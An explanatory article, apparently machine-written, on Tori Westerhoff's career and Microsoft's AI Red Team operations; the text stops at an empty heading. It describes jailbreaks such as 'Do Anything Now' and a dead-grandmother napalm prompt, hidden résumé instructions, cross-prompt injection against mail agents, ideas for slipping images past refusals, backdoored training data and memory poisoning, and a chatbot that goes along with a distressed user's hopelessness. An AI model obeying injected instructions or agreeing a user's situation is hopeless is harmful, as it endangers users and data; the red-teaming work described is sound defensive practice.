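# Tori Westerhoff: career and work directing Microsoft's AI Red Team operations

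## Education and work before the AI Red Team

Tori (Victoria) Westerhoff directs operations for Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI models and products before release to find how they could cause harm. Operations staff carry out the tests, while other members of the team do research or write testing software. Westerhoff came from outside cybersecurity, the field from which red teams usually recruit. She studied cognitive neuroscience at Yale, advised American security agencies as a consultant, earned an MBA at Wharton, and worked on workforce data and on augmented and virtual reality at Microsoft before joining the team.

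In AI red teaming, people act as attackers or ordinary users and look for ways an AI system can cause harm. The term "red team" dates to US military simulations of the 1960s and later spread to cybersecurity, according to Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to stress test* (2022). The article also describes how one member of Microsoft's team tried to confuse an AI system with a single image, then with several, and finally gained control of it by replaying a sequence of images in a loop.

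Microsoft officially established the AI Red Team in 2018, and at first its members looked mainly for traditional security flaws. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, widened their work to include testing for hateful, violent or biased output. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that they had tested more than 100 such products by January 2025.

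Westerhoff explained how this differs from older practice in an interview with a conference organiser, the AI Summit Series' *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025). Conventional red teaming is double-blind: the testers imitate an adversary, and the people responsible for the target may not know that anyone is attacking it. She described Microsoft's AI Red Team as single-blind. Its testers have inside information about the product and cooperate with the product team, the engineers who build the system and fix what the testers find. Those engineers can then work on mitigations, changes that make a harm less likely or less serious, before any customer uses the product. (The borrowed term fits loosely, since it is not obvious who is still blind when both sides know about the test.)

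Her testers also imitate well-meaning people, who can still use an AI system in a way that "veers harmful", as she put it in *Why Tori Westerhoff says we should talk to strangers*, an episode of the software podcast Hanselminutes. Her education is relevant to this work because the team has to know something about how ordinary people think and behave.

### Cognitive neuroscience at Yale

The public biographies and interviews give only a rough order for Westerhoff's degrees and her jobs before the red team, with no dates. She first went to Yale, where she studied cognitive neuroscience (how brain activity produces perception, memory and choice) and concentrated on decision-making.

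On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Westerhoff called neuroscience her personal "in" to red teaming. She said much of the manipulation of chatbots is social engineering, which in security means tricking a person into giving something away. An attacker may be able to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards without writing any code. She also sees human heuristics, the shortcuts people use to judge things quickly, in AI models, and treats them as a metaphor for where the models might be weak. It is plausible that models share these shortcuts, since they learned from text people wrote.

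Westerhoff gave the AI Summit Series two examples, both from visual perception. In one, people are very good at recognising faces by the eyes, so a tester might cover the eyes in a picture and see whether the model then does something it should not. She did not elaborate, but a product might, for instance, refuse to alter photographs of real people. If the model detects a person mainly by the eyes, a black bar across them could get the photograph past the refusal, though the bar would probably change nothing if the model also uses hair, outline and clothing. The tester uses what is known about human vision to guess which part of the input matters most, then checks whether the guess holds for this model.

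The other example is the blind spot, the patch of each retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no light-sensitive cells. People do not notice a hole in their vision because the brain fills the gap with the surrounding texture. Westerhoff said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do much the same thing and will fill in holes in photographs. Only models that handle images as well as text can do this. The weakness would be that a model readily invents what is missing. A tester could leave out the one element that a safeguard would catch, supply everything around it, and see whether the model fills in the forbidden part.

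These are Westerhoff's analogies, not experimental findings. She offered them as an "allegory or framework" and phrased the one about eyes as a question. Neither shows that a model recognises faces or fills gaps the way the brain does. An image model fills a hole because its training rewarded plausible completions, and two different systems can make the same mistake for unrelated reasons. This matters less for red teaming than it would for science, because an analogy that suggests ten attacks is useful even if only one works, and the nine failures take little effort.

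It is harder to tell how much the training adds. Westerhoff told the AI Summit Series that her background sets her methods apart from those of someone with a cybersecurity education, but she did not name a flaw, there or on the Microsoft Research podcast, that she had found this way and a conventional tester had missed. Neither interviewer pressed her for one. The AI Summit Series was promoting an event on whose advisory board she sat, and Microsoft Research belongs to her employer. The interviews are weak evidence that her training affects the tests, though they are good evidence that she sees a connection.

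Westerhoff discussed her research area, decision-making, at more length with Scott Hanselman, the host of Hanselminutes. She distinguished assessing a situation from choosing among options, and said that language models tend to take people straight to the options. Hanselman gave the example of a couple who cannot decide on dinner. A chatbot will suggest restaurants, and Westerhoff granted that this can help, since the list may include places neither of them had thought of. But they still have not asked themselves whether they want something warm or comforting, or whether they should eat some vegetables. In her view, answering such questions teaches people how their values bear on a decision and leads to a better outcome. Busy and tired people are the most likely to skip them. She referred to research on decision fatigue, the decline in people's choices after they have made many, but did not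 name a study.

She added that she thinks about this a good deal in red teaming. She did not describe a test for it. One would be difficult to design, because a change in how somebody makes decisions would show only over many conversations, all of which might be unobjectionable, whereas a tester can recognise instructions for a weapon in a single answer.

Hanselman wondered whether some young people adopt a label such as social anxiety and stop there. Westerhoff replied that every such label covers a massive spectrum, and that a person's circumstances shape how it shows. She said her team meets the same problem when it imitates users. Testers who build a character from the top three search results for a condition end up testing the product against a stereotype, so the team tries to add context until the imagined user resembles someone who might exist.

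### National-security consulting

Westerhoff began her career as a national-security strategy consultant. The speaker biography for RAISE's online talk *How Microsoft Blends Safety and Security in AI Red Teaming* names the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI among the agencies she supported. Official biographies add the CIA and the State Department, and name her employer as Deloitte, the consulting and accounting firm. Deloitte has a large national-security practice. Its *Innovative defense, security and justice solutions for today* lists defence, homeland security, intelligence and justice organisations as clients, and offers them services ranging from handling digital threats to preparing staff for new technology. Details of Westerhoff's own work for the agencies are not public.

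Westerhoff told the AI Summit Series that the work taught her how a vulnerability that looks minor can build into serious harm in a particular product and industry. She now coaches product teams on what she calls "tertiary effects", which appear a couple of steps after the flaw itself.

A case from another of her interviews, *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* on the programming podcast Talk Python, illustrates that kind of tracing. The guests discussed résumés in which applicants hide invisible instructions to sway the AI system that screens applications. The flaw is that the model treats a line in a document as an instruction. The direct effect is small, since one applicant ranks higher than he or she should. The podcast did not take the case further, but if the trick became widely known, the screening tool would favour applicants who cheat, and the employer would interview the wrong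 people without knowing why. For a bank or a government agency filling sensitive posts, that would be a security problem. The same flaw in a tool that summarises holiday brochures would hardly matter. An engineer who looks only at the model would see the same bug in both tools, which seems to be Westerhoff's point when she says that the risk lies in how people apply the technology as well as in the code.

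The lesson is sound, but people also learn it outside national security. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and appeared in the same episode of the Microsoft Research podcast, described a version of it as ordinary cybersecurity practice. He said nobody can defend everything, so an organisation needs "a hierarchy of harm". Martin had also come to the field from outside, after 17 years in government with some national-security experience.

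Westerhoff credits consulting with helping her think about critical industries, and it may have taught her where a failure does the most damage. That work also overlaps with what her team looks for. On Talk Python, she listed national security among the AI-specific harms in the team's scope and noted that it was her own background.

### Wharton and the first jobs at Microsoft

Westerhoff has an MBA from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Official biographies also mention a leadership fellowship there and research with the Wharton Neuroscience Initiative. The initiative says it uses brain and cognitive science, together with AI and large data sets, to find new approaches to business problems. Her research was therefore close to the subject she had studied at Yale and to the question of how people decide. She has drawn no particular lesson from the degree in her interviews about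 red teaming. On Talk Python, she mentions it in a quick list, then says she has "bounced all the way around".

At Microsoft she first worked in two areas that had little to do with security. According to the RAISE biography, she led initiatives in people analytics, the use of employee data to guide decisions on matters such as hiring and the organisation of work, and in the monetization of augmented and virtual reality. The biography gives no job title for either role. Kathleen Sullivan, who hosts the Microsoft Research podcast, introduced Westerhoff as a former strategist in the field.

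When Sullivan asked how these experiences had shaped her leadership of the red team, Westerhoff joked that it was the only role that would ever combine her "entire patchwork LinkedIn résumé". She said she had worked in augmented and virtual reality during the period of the metaverse, the industry's name for shared virtual worlds, and that this work, along with national security, had taught her to operate at "breakneck speed" while the technology kept changing.

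The red team makes the same demand. Westerhoff says its members are never doing what they were doing three months earlier, because new models keep arriving with new abilities and the team has to work out how to break them. A specialist's knowledge of existing attacks quickly becomes less useful, which may help explain why Microsoft gave the job to someone who had already changed fields several times.

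## Joining the AI Red Team, and the colleagues there

Westerhoff would not have been an obvious recruit for the AI Red Team in its first years. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, first brought together cybersecurity experts to look for weaknesses in machine-learning systems, much as Microsoft's other red teams did for ordinary software. The team began to want people with other backgrounds only after generative AI changed what it had to test.

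Siva Kumar dates the team's founding to 2018 in an April 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, and the team's own paper gives the same year. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) puts the launch in 2019. The team may have needed some months to start work, or the later date may be a mistake, but 2018 has better support.

### From machine-learning security to generative AI

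Researchers had already made an image-recognition system mistake a panda for a gibbon. Siva Kumar recalls in the SC Media column that people in industry were unconcerned because they did not think the principle applied to their own systems. His team set out to show that it did.

An early operation helped to persuade them. *Microsoft’s AI Red Team Gloriously Leaps from Hiding* (Newman, 2023) describes an attack on a Microsoft cloud service that had a machine-learning component. The testers found that malicious requests let them create virtual machines (the emulated computers that cloud customers use) where they chose, and then degrade the service for other customers, a "noisy neighbor" attack. They attacked an offline copy of the system, so no real customers were affected. Siva Kumar said this was when people at the company got the point. The harm was still of a conventional kind, though,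 and testing for it didn't require a psychologist.

On Azure Security Podcast's *Episode 90* (2024), team members Amanda Minnich and Pete Bryan described how the work then changed. Minnich had been on the team for about two and a half years and Bryan for about six weeks. Early operations took three to four months, served customers inside and outside Microsoft, and dealt with models already in use. The team needed a few years to find its focus and convince others that AI security deserved its own specialists. Meanwhile, it published material for outsiders, including a catalogue of machine learning threats written with the research organisation MITRE in 2020 and an automated testing tool called Counterfit.

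Then the team got access to GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. According to Siva Kumar, the team's tools, procedures and list of known failures all stopped working, and "we had to start all over again". He does not give the technical reasons, but some are easy to guess. A tester attacking an image classifier only has to check whether the label changed, but somebody has to read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it is harmful. The answer also varies from one attempt to the next. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online that the same attack might work one, ten or ninety times in 100 tries, so testers have to find out how often it works as well as whether it can.

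The likely attackers changed too. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other advanced adversaries. His team still does that, but it also imitates what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", someone with a browser, some imagination and plenty of time. Such people found many of the important jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety instructions.

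By January 2024 an operation lasted two to three weeks and took place before release. The team had grown to "maybe seven times" its size 18 months earlier, according to a guess made on the Azure Security Podcast. Microsoft has not published a headcount to confirm this. If the guess is roughly right, at least six in seven members had joined within those 18 months.

### Why the team looked beyond cybersecurity

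While Siva Kumar's group was attacking machine-learning systems, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers from around Microsoft in studying whether generative AI could cause responsible AI harms, such as biased or offensive output, either because someone provoked them or because developers had missed flaws. In July 2024, Ray reported in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a feature for Microsoft, that the groups had joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Ray does not date the merger, but Siva Kumar was already telling Newman in August 2023 that the team did both kinds of work, so its purpose had changed by then. In 2026 he told CSO Online that his team included a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons.

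He hires such people more to judge a model's answers than to provoke them. Before a model reaches customers, the team checks that it cannot give serious help with, for example, spreading a toxin through the air. A security engineer might well get the model to produce instructions but probably could not tell whether they would work, and instructions that don't work are much less dangerous. Siva Kumar makes a similar point about people who turn to a chatbot in distress, perhaps after the death of a pet. The tester has to write as such a person would, and then recognise a reply that could make things worse.

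The team's members also speak 17 languages between them, and Siva Kumar said in the SC Media column that 95% of them speak more than one. He wants them to catch harms that an English-speaking tester with Western assumptions would overlook. Bryan, who came from cybersecurity research, also found the work much broader than he was used to. He told CSO Online that the team needs people who think deeply about psychosocial harm and how misinformation spreads.

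Security engineers remained just as necessary. In the same column, Siva Kumar writes that traditional security exploits "still rule". He also reports that when the team looked through forums where people trade jailbreaks, the popular ones were homemade prompts such as "Do Anything Now", in which the user tells the model to behave as if it had no restrictions. The team found no sign there of the elaborate strings of characters that researchers generate with algorithms. So an attacker can do a lot without training in security or neuroscience, and the case for specialists is stronger for assessing the output than for carrying out the attack. Westerhoff's account of joining, however, is mostly about the attack.

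### How Westerhoff came in

Westerhoff told Microsoft Research that she got "hooked" by the resemblance between manipulating a chatbot and manipulating a person. She has not said publicly who recruited her or whether she applied.

Colleagues with more conventional backgrounds had noticed the same resemblance. On the Azure Security Podcast, Minnich and Bryan described a jailbreak that was circulating at the time. A model will normally refuse a direct request for a napalm recipe, but it may comply if the user asks it to play a dead grandmother who worked in a chemical plant and used to recite the recipe as a bedtime story. They pointed out that most technical security work doesn't involve convincing the target to misbehave. One of the hosts suggested that jailbreaking lies somewhere between social engineering and a technical attack, and the guests broadly agreed. They were careful not to take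 the comparison too far, since researchers still disagree about how much a language model understands, but they mentioned a recent paper on the effect of persuasive language in jailbreaks.

This makes Westerhoff's account easy to believe. It also means that people could see the likeness without having her degree. The degree may have mattered most in getting her interested.

The date she joined the team is not public. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, from January 2025, lists Victoria Westerhoff as an author, so she was probably working with the team by the end of 2024. Ray's feature does not show whether she was there earlier. It mentions a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, and Westerhoff has both backgrounds, but Ray lists them as two separate experts and names neither. A team that had grown so quickly could easily have had another neuroscientist.

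Her titles are better documented, although they do not form a clear sequence. The latest dated one comes from Fast Company's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*.

| Date | Source | How it describes Westerhoff |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | RAISE | Heads "AI Safety Red Teaming" |
| Mid-2025 | Microsoft Research | Principal director on the AI Red Team |
| July 2025 | The AI Summit Series | "AI Red Team Leader" in the headline; leads the team's operations in the text |
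| March 2026 | Fast Company | Principal AI security researcher |

Official biographies combine the last of these with a second title, Director of AI Red Team Operations.

The table lists the RAISE notice first because its wording seems to be the earliest, though that is a guess. The notice mentions only safety. By mid-2025 Sullivan was introducing Westerhoff on the Microsoft Research podcast as the leader of all security and safety operations and of dangerous capability testing. Her job may have grown in between, but the RAISE talk was about combining safety with security, so "AI Safety" could just be a loose label for the whole job.

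Most likely, "principal AI security researcher", the title used in 2026, is her formal grade and "director" describes what she does. The word "researcher" does not necessarily mean that she had moved into research. In the Fast Company article she talks about testing everything from a single product feature to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), which is operations work. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that she had changed jobs.

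### Research, tools and operations

Westerhoff's operations staff usually work to a launch deadline. Tool developers write software such as PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, so that testers do not have to type every prompt by hand. According to the Azure Security Podcast interview, PyRIT sends a model thousands or tens of thousands of prompts on some operations and scores the replies. Researchers look for new methods of attack and study questions that would take longer than a two- or three-week operation allows.

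Minnich has worked in both operations and research. She has a doctorate in computer science, and a biography at SC Media lists earlier jobs at Sandia National Laboratories and the security company Mandiant, where she used machine learning to classify malware, and at Twitter, where she looked for foreign interference in elections. In January 2024 she said she had mainly been an operator at Microsoft, meaning she carried out the tests. Microsoft later introduced her at its Ignite conference as a principal research manager leading a group called Long-Term Ops and Research. The "Ops" in that name suggests that her group is not strictly separate from Westerhoff's part of the team.

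Blake Bullwinkel, a researcher on the team, studies how generative models behave under attack, according to his Microsoft profile. His work considers both near-term risks and the design of sturdier systems. He is the first author of the paper on 100 products, which drew on the team's operations, so the team's research evidently depends on its testers' findings.

A recent example of the longer-term work is a November post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), which the red team wrote with Microsoft's Defender researchers. Bullwinkel is a co-author. *Trained to betray* is about coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user. Developers often take an existing model and train it further, using datasets or saved copies of models that somebody else made. If an attacker has tampered with this material, the finished agent can run malicious code on the developer's machine. A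 tester who first sees the agent a few weeks before launch could easily miss this, since the damage was done during training and the agent may behave normally most of the time.

Agents have also brought the AI Red Team closer to Microsoft's conventional red teams. Bryan told CSO Online that they remain separate organisations but increasingly work together. An example from the Azure Security Podcast shows why. A company connects a model to a database and instructs it never to delete anything. If the database itself would accept a delete command, the instruction is the only protection, and a user who persuades the model to ignore it can destroy the data. To see the whole problem, a tester needs to understand both how models can be persuaded and how access control works.

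### Who leads the team

Journalists and conference organisers have described three different people as the team's leader. Ray wrote in July 2024 that Siva Kumar "leads" it. The same year, BruCON, a Belgian security conference, said Bryan "leads Microsoft's AI Red Team". In 2025, the AI Summit Series described Westerhoff as the team's leader in a headline.

Siva Kumar has the best claim to be considered the leader of the whole team, since he founded it and was still calling it "my team" in June 2026. His formal position is less clear because he signs himself "Data Cowboy", as he did in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026), which announced an alliance with outside researchers that July.

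Bryan's position is less clear. He came from the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center, where he led a group that developed ways for Microsoft's security products to detect attackers. In January 2024 he described his new work as part of the team's operations. CSO Online calls him the technical lead, which would be consistent with Siva Kumar's and Westerhoff's roles. The BruCON biography is harder to reconcile with those roles. Bryan may have run the team day to day for a time, or the biography may have left out a qualifying word.

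The sources disagree less about Westerhoff's role. The AI Summit Series wrote that she leads the team's operations, and Sullivan said much the same on Microsoft's podcast. No public organisation chart shows whether she reports to Siva Kumar or whether Bryan has any authority over her testers.

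## Directing the red team's operations

Westerhoff manages the people who carry out the AI Red Team's tests. Official biographies say she also sets strategy for security breaches, responsible AI harms, and the dangers of frontier models. Sullivan said when introducing her on the Microsoft Research podcast that the work directly informs "C-suite decision-makers" at Microsoft.

Westerhoff also oversees dangerous capability testing. While an ordinary operation looks for ways to make a particular product misbehave, these tests check what a model could do at its worst, for example whether it could give serious help with a weapon. In 2026 Fast Company listed chemical, biological and nuclear threats among the team's concerns, along with loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight. Siva Kumar argued in his SC Media column that PyRIT cannot assess such capabilities without human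 experts.

Some of those experts work outside Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company worked over the previous year with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. How they divide the work with Westerhoff's staff is not public.

### Why she calls the tests "single blind"

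Westerhoff calls the tests single blind because her testers work openly with the product's engineers. A covert exercise also tests the defenders, showing whether they notice an intruder and how quickly they react. Her testers can't measure this because the engineers are expecting them. That matters little before launch, when the product has no customers to protect.

The testers' inside information about the product saves time. An outsider might spend most of a short operation finding out which databases a chatbot can search. But inside information also makes the findings harder to interpret. A tester who has seen the design may find a flaw that real attackers would never come across, so a successful attack shows that a harm is possible but is weak evidence of how likely it is. The engineers should probably fix the flaw anyway, but an executive deciding whether to launch the product would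 also want to know the likelihood.

### The course of an operation

Westerhoff has described the general order of the work in interviews. The Copilot Cowork case in Microsoft's 2026 report illustrates it, although the red team did only part of the work on Cowork. Cowork is an AI agent that carries out tasks in a company's Microsoft 365 account, such as sending emails with attachments and arranging meetings.

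The testers first need to know what the system can access and do. For an agent like Cowork, that would include whose files it can open, which actions it can take without approval, and whether it reads material from outside the company.

They then choose the worst plausible outcome. Westerhoff told Microsoft Research that for every product, the team asks which critical vulnerability would affect people most and whether it can actually occur. For Cowork, Microsoft's reviewers and the red team together settled on several main risks, including cross-prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. The hidden text in the résumés discussed on Talk Python works the same way. For an agent with access to a company's mail, the worst result might be sending confidential documents to a stranger.

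Westerhoff said her team adapts its tests to each product, based on the systems the AI can use, the data it can see, and how far people trust it. The same hidden instruction might make a chatbot write a misleading summary but make an agent send an email. Trust matters because people who rely on a system are less likely to check what it has done. She described part of this work as "mechanizing empathy", which seems to mean working out in detail how somebody would use or misuse the product, and then doing it.

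When an attack succeeds, the testers give the product team the evidence and try to identify the pattern behind the attack. If engineers block only the exact wording that worked, an attacker can reword it. Westerhoff wants engineers to fix related cases too.

Product teams and platform security staff fix the failures that the red team finds. Westerhoff calls the red team an "indicator light" and the product team the "mechanic", while platform security staff make the changes that have to work across many products. Her team tests before these mitigations are in place, so some failures are to be expected. Cowork's developers added several safeguards to those already in Microsoft 365. The agent can use only what its user has permission to use, warns the user about suspected injections, and asks for approval before sending or changing anything.

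As an exception to the last rule, Cowork doesn't have to ask if the user gave permission in the original instructions. This is understandable, since an assistant that asks about every email isn't much help. But a broad instruction at the start, such as telling the agent to answer all of today's messages, could remove the check that would have caught a bad one.

Other mitigations make a product less useful. When the developers of MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft image generator, reviewed child safety, they found that it could put children in a picture when the prompt had only implied them, as with people jumping on a trampoline. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. (Microsoft credits this work to the model's developers, and does not mention the AI Red Team.)

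Finally, someone has to check whether the mitigation worked, which Westerhoff regards as a separate job, the "full workup". Her testers establish that a failure can happen, and measurement staff then run large sets of prompts to find out how often it does. In a July 2024 feature, Microsoft said that findings went from the red team to a Responsible AI Measurement Team and then to the groups that would address them. The company had followed much the same order with the new Bing, its chatbot-based search engine. By Microsoft's account, red team findings informed both the measurements and the mitigations before the product shipped.

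The separation makes sense because testers concentrate on whatever seems likely to fail, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often a product fails in ordinary use. Cowork's developers ran their own evaluations, and Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks. It gives no figures or baseline, so readers cannot judge how much the safeguards achieved.

### Tools for testers and engineers

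Microsoft has turned some of the team's methods into products that others can use. PyRIT is free, and in April 2025 the company introduced the AI Red Teaming Agent on Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Westerhoff said her team had put many of its "assets and insights" into the agent that year, and that users would get "a little taste" of the team's daily work. A customer who builds a chatbot on the platform can run automated attacks on it without hiring a red team, though the agent lacks the knowledge of the customer's business that Westerhoff considers so important.

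Microsoft released RAMPART in May 2026 for engineers to use while they are building a system. It is based on PyRIT, which Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) describes as suited to security researchers probing a system that has already been built. Microsoft says in *Responsible AI in 2026* that RAMPART turns red team findings into repeatable tests.

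Westerhoff's testers leave after a few weeks, but the product keeps changing. If engineers later replace the underlying model, an old flaw may return. A saved test could catch that flaw, but it would not replace the next operation because it covers only what somebody has already found.

### What the team learned from 100 products

The team described its methods most fully in a January 2025 paper on its red teaming of more than 100 generative AI products. Westerhoff was one of the paper's 26 authors. By then the team had carried out more than 80 operations, some covering several products. Nearly half of the products were apps and features, and the rest were models, plugins and copilots (Microsoft's name for AI assistants built into other software).

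Microsoft (2025) presented the paper's lessons as practical advice for security professionals, with five case studies. The authors describe every case under the same five headings, which they call an ontology. One of the cases concerns a chatbot's replies to a user in distress:

| Heading | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | A chatbot built on a large language model |
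| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A distressed user who means no harm |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | What the testers do | Role-play over several turns of conversation |
| Weakness | The fault that lets the failure happen | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | The harm that could follow | Damage to the user's mental health |

The second heading departs most from ordinary security practice because it covers a case with no attacker. A description that required hostile intent would exclude that case.

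Suppose the tester poses as someone who has lost a job and sees no point in looking for another. The chatbot may answer the first message well but start agreeing that things are hopeless by the sixth, because models tend to go along with the user. A single-prompt test would miss this, so the tester has to continue the conversation in character.

Judging the chatbot's replies is harder still. A reply that gives only a helpline number would pass a simple checklist, but the user might feel dismissed. A warmer reply might comfort the user, or it might encourage them to depend on the chatbot and avoid other people. The published case explains how to approach such a test but gives no failure rate. That is a gap, though any single percentage would depend heavily on who decided which replies were harmful.

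Microsoft has since introduced a Sensitive Interactions Policy for these situations. The policy, described in the 2026 report, requires product teams to take steps against humanlike behaviour in chatbots and to set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Work on measuring these risks has been slower, and a task force at MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, was still discussing how to define them and how to tell whether a mitigation reduces them.

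The paper draws the same general lesson, that responsible AI harms are widespread but hard to measure. Another of its cases shows a simpler form of the problem. Testers asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying the sex of either, and checked which sex it drew in each role. One picture of a male boss and a female secretary doesn't show bias, since such offices exist, so testers have to repeat the prompt many times and count the results.

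In other lessons, the authors advise testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it, which is similar to how Westerhoff describes her work. They report that simple attacks often succeed, and they recommend automation to test more widely, but not to replace human judgement.

They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark uses a fixed set of questions to compare models on harms that are already defined, while red teamers can look for new ones.

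One case illustrates Siva Kumar's point about traditional security exploits. An AI application for processing video had an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources without persuading a language model to do anything. The authors conclude that language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones, and that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Defenders can still make attacks more expensive, which is also how Westerhoff described the aim to Microsoft Research.

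These lessons come from the authors' experience with their own team, not from controlled comparisons of methods. Their advice is most convincing where a case supports it, as the video application does, and less so where it amounts to a general preference for human judgement.

### The workload since then, and outside help

The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as in 2024, according to Microsoft's report. That implies about 67 in 2024. If Microsoft counts operations the same way the paper does, the team carried out more of them in 2025 than in all the years the paper covers. The total is only a rough guide to the amount of work, because one operation may concern a single feature and another a frontier model.

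The team's subject matter has changed too. Microsoft says the team has deepened its expertise in memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the memory of an AI system that remembers past conversations. The team has also worked on detecting whether models that anyone can download contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has trained into them.

When Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026, he argued that a larger staff would not cover every language and specialism. The first part of EXTRA consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Some study attacks on AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. Siva Kumar explained that Microsoft attached no conditions because it did not want to steer the research towards product requirements. As a result, Microsoft cannot count on the labs to produce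 results that Westerhoff's testers could use.

Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for Tseng's research. This is the only gift whose size is clear, and it is not large. If the other 17 labs received the same amount, the gifts would total $450,000.

The second part of EXTRA is closer to Westerhoff's job. Microsoft is building a network of outside specialists who can take part in operations, for example because they know a language or a type of attack that the staff do not. Microsoft had already worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red teaming over the previous year. The announcement does not give the size of the network. It names Minnich and Bullwinkel among the people thanked but does not mention Westerhoff, so there is no good reason to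 credit her with the programme.

### Authority over launches

Some press coverage in 2026 suggested that the team can stop a product from launching. *Inside Microsoft S Ai Red Team*, an article by Delafosse, reproduces the introduction to one news report in its source list. That introduction states that the team evaluates all AI systems before launch and "halts them if necessary". The article itself makes a stronger claim, referring to "direct launch-blocking authority", but it is not independent evidence because a text generator wrote it in 76 seconds.

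Microsoft's own accounts describe an advisory role. Westerhoff told The AI Summit Series that her team informs business risk decisions. Her comparison with an indicator light also suggests an advisory role, since a warning light does not stop the car. Briefly's *Neuroscientists and military vets* quotes a similar line from El País's 2026 report on the team, which says red teams break the technology "so that others can rebuild it".

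People outside the red team carry out the formal checks before a release. According to Microsoft's 2026 report, product teams submit generative AI releases for review against the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules. The Sensitive Uses team, part of the Office of Responsible AI, further reviews uses that could seriously affect someone's safety, rights or opportunities. Cowork went through this second review. The red team helped identify the risks, but Microsoft does not say it approved the release.

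The numbers also make a general veto unlikely. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, while the red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. The periods overlap by only six months, and one operation can cover several products. But the difference is far too big for the team to have tested everything, so the claim that it evaluates all AI systems can't be right. RAISE's notice for Westerhoff's talk, which mentions only "high risk" generative AI, is more believable.

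So the team most likely advises while others decide. Microsoft doesn't describe the team as having a veto in any of its accounts. In practice, advice may sometimes have nearly the same effect as a veto, because an executive who has just seen a product leak confidential files would find it hard to approve the launch. The reporter may have meant no more than that. Cowork was released with added safeguards, and it is unclear how often, if ever, the team's findings have kept a product from being released at all.

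## Public statements on AI security

Westerhoff has explained her views on AI security mainly in two interviews from mid-2025. One was for the Microsoft Research podcast. The AI Summit Series published the other on 8 July to promote the AI Summit, a one-day event on 5 August alongside Black Hat USA, a large security conference. Westerhoff sat on the summit's advisory board, although she had never attended the event. She has also been a guest on Sprocket Security's podcast, Ahead of the Breach, and is listed as a speaker by the RSA Conference, an annual security gathering in San Francisco. Her March 2026 comments to Fast Company did not add to these views.

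### AI security as part of cybersecurity

"We aren't creating an entirely new industry of AI security," Westerhoff told Microsoft Research. Her reasons were that much of what people discuss under that name consists of traditional security flaws, and that business leaders already trust the established security frameworks when they make decisions. If those frameworks cover AI, an executive who knows how to weigh a data breach can also use them to weigh an AI system that leaks data.

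In the same episode, Ciaran Martin reduced the main cybersecurity frameworks to five steps: work out what most needs protecting, guard the perimeter, detect intruders who get past it, limit the damage, and recover. A company can apply these steps to an AI agent with access to company mail by deciding which files the agent must never send, restricting its permissions, logging its actions, cutting it off when something goes wrong, and changing any passwords it has leaked.

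They are much less useful when a chatbot agrees with a distressed user that everything is hopeless. Nobody has broken in, the logs show an ordinary conversation, and restoring a backup would not undo the harm to the user. Westerhoff's position is therefore stronger for security breaches than for responsible AI harms, which are also part of her job. She partly allows for this, since she wants the updated frameworks to distinguish cases where AI helps attackers do familiar damage from cases where it creates a new harm. Her team's practice is also broader than cybersecurity, since the abstract of her RAISE talk describes combining security methods with machine-learning attacks and safety frameworks.

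Siva Kumar makes a more modest comparison in his SC Media column, where he writes that AI red teaming and traditional cybersecurity are the same "in one important way", because both are a continuous game of cat and mouse. That would still be true if AI security became a separate profession.

### A shared vocabulary

Westerhoff wants companies and governments to use the same terms for AI threats, which she thinks would lead to common goals. She told Microsoft Research that without common terms, many people worry about the same thing but describe it differently. She praised the frameworks of MITRE and of NIST, the US standards agency, for making common terms possible for companies of any size.

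Microsoft, for example, calls hidden instructions in an email or web page "cross-prompt injection", while many others in the industry call them "indirect prompt injection". An engineer at a small company who searches for advice under one name could easily miss advice that uses the other.

Others at Microsoft are also working on vocabulary. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced a white paper by Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The paper includes a shared taxonomy of the risks. This is a start, but the terms will help Westerhoff's small company only if others adopt them.

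Martin was more cautious about standards. He thought they could take an organisation 80 or 90% of the way, after which people have to use their judgement, and he warned that very demanding standards keep new companies out of the market. The second warning hardly applies to a vocabulary, which is easy to adopt. But people still have to use their judgement, because two companies can both report that they tested for prompt injection when one spent an afternoon on it and the other a month.

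### People from other fields

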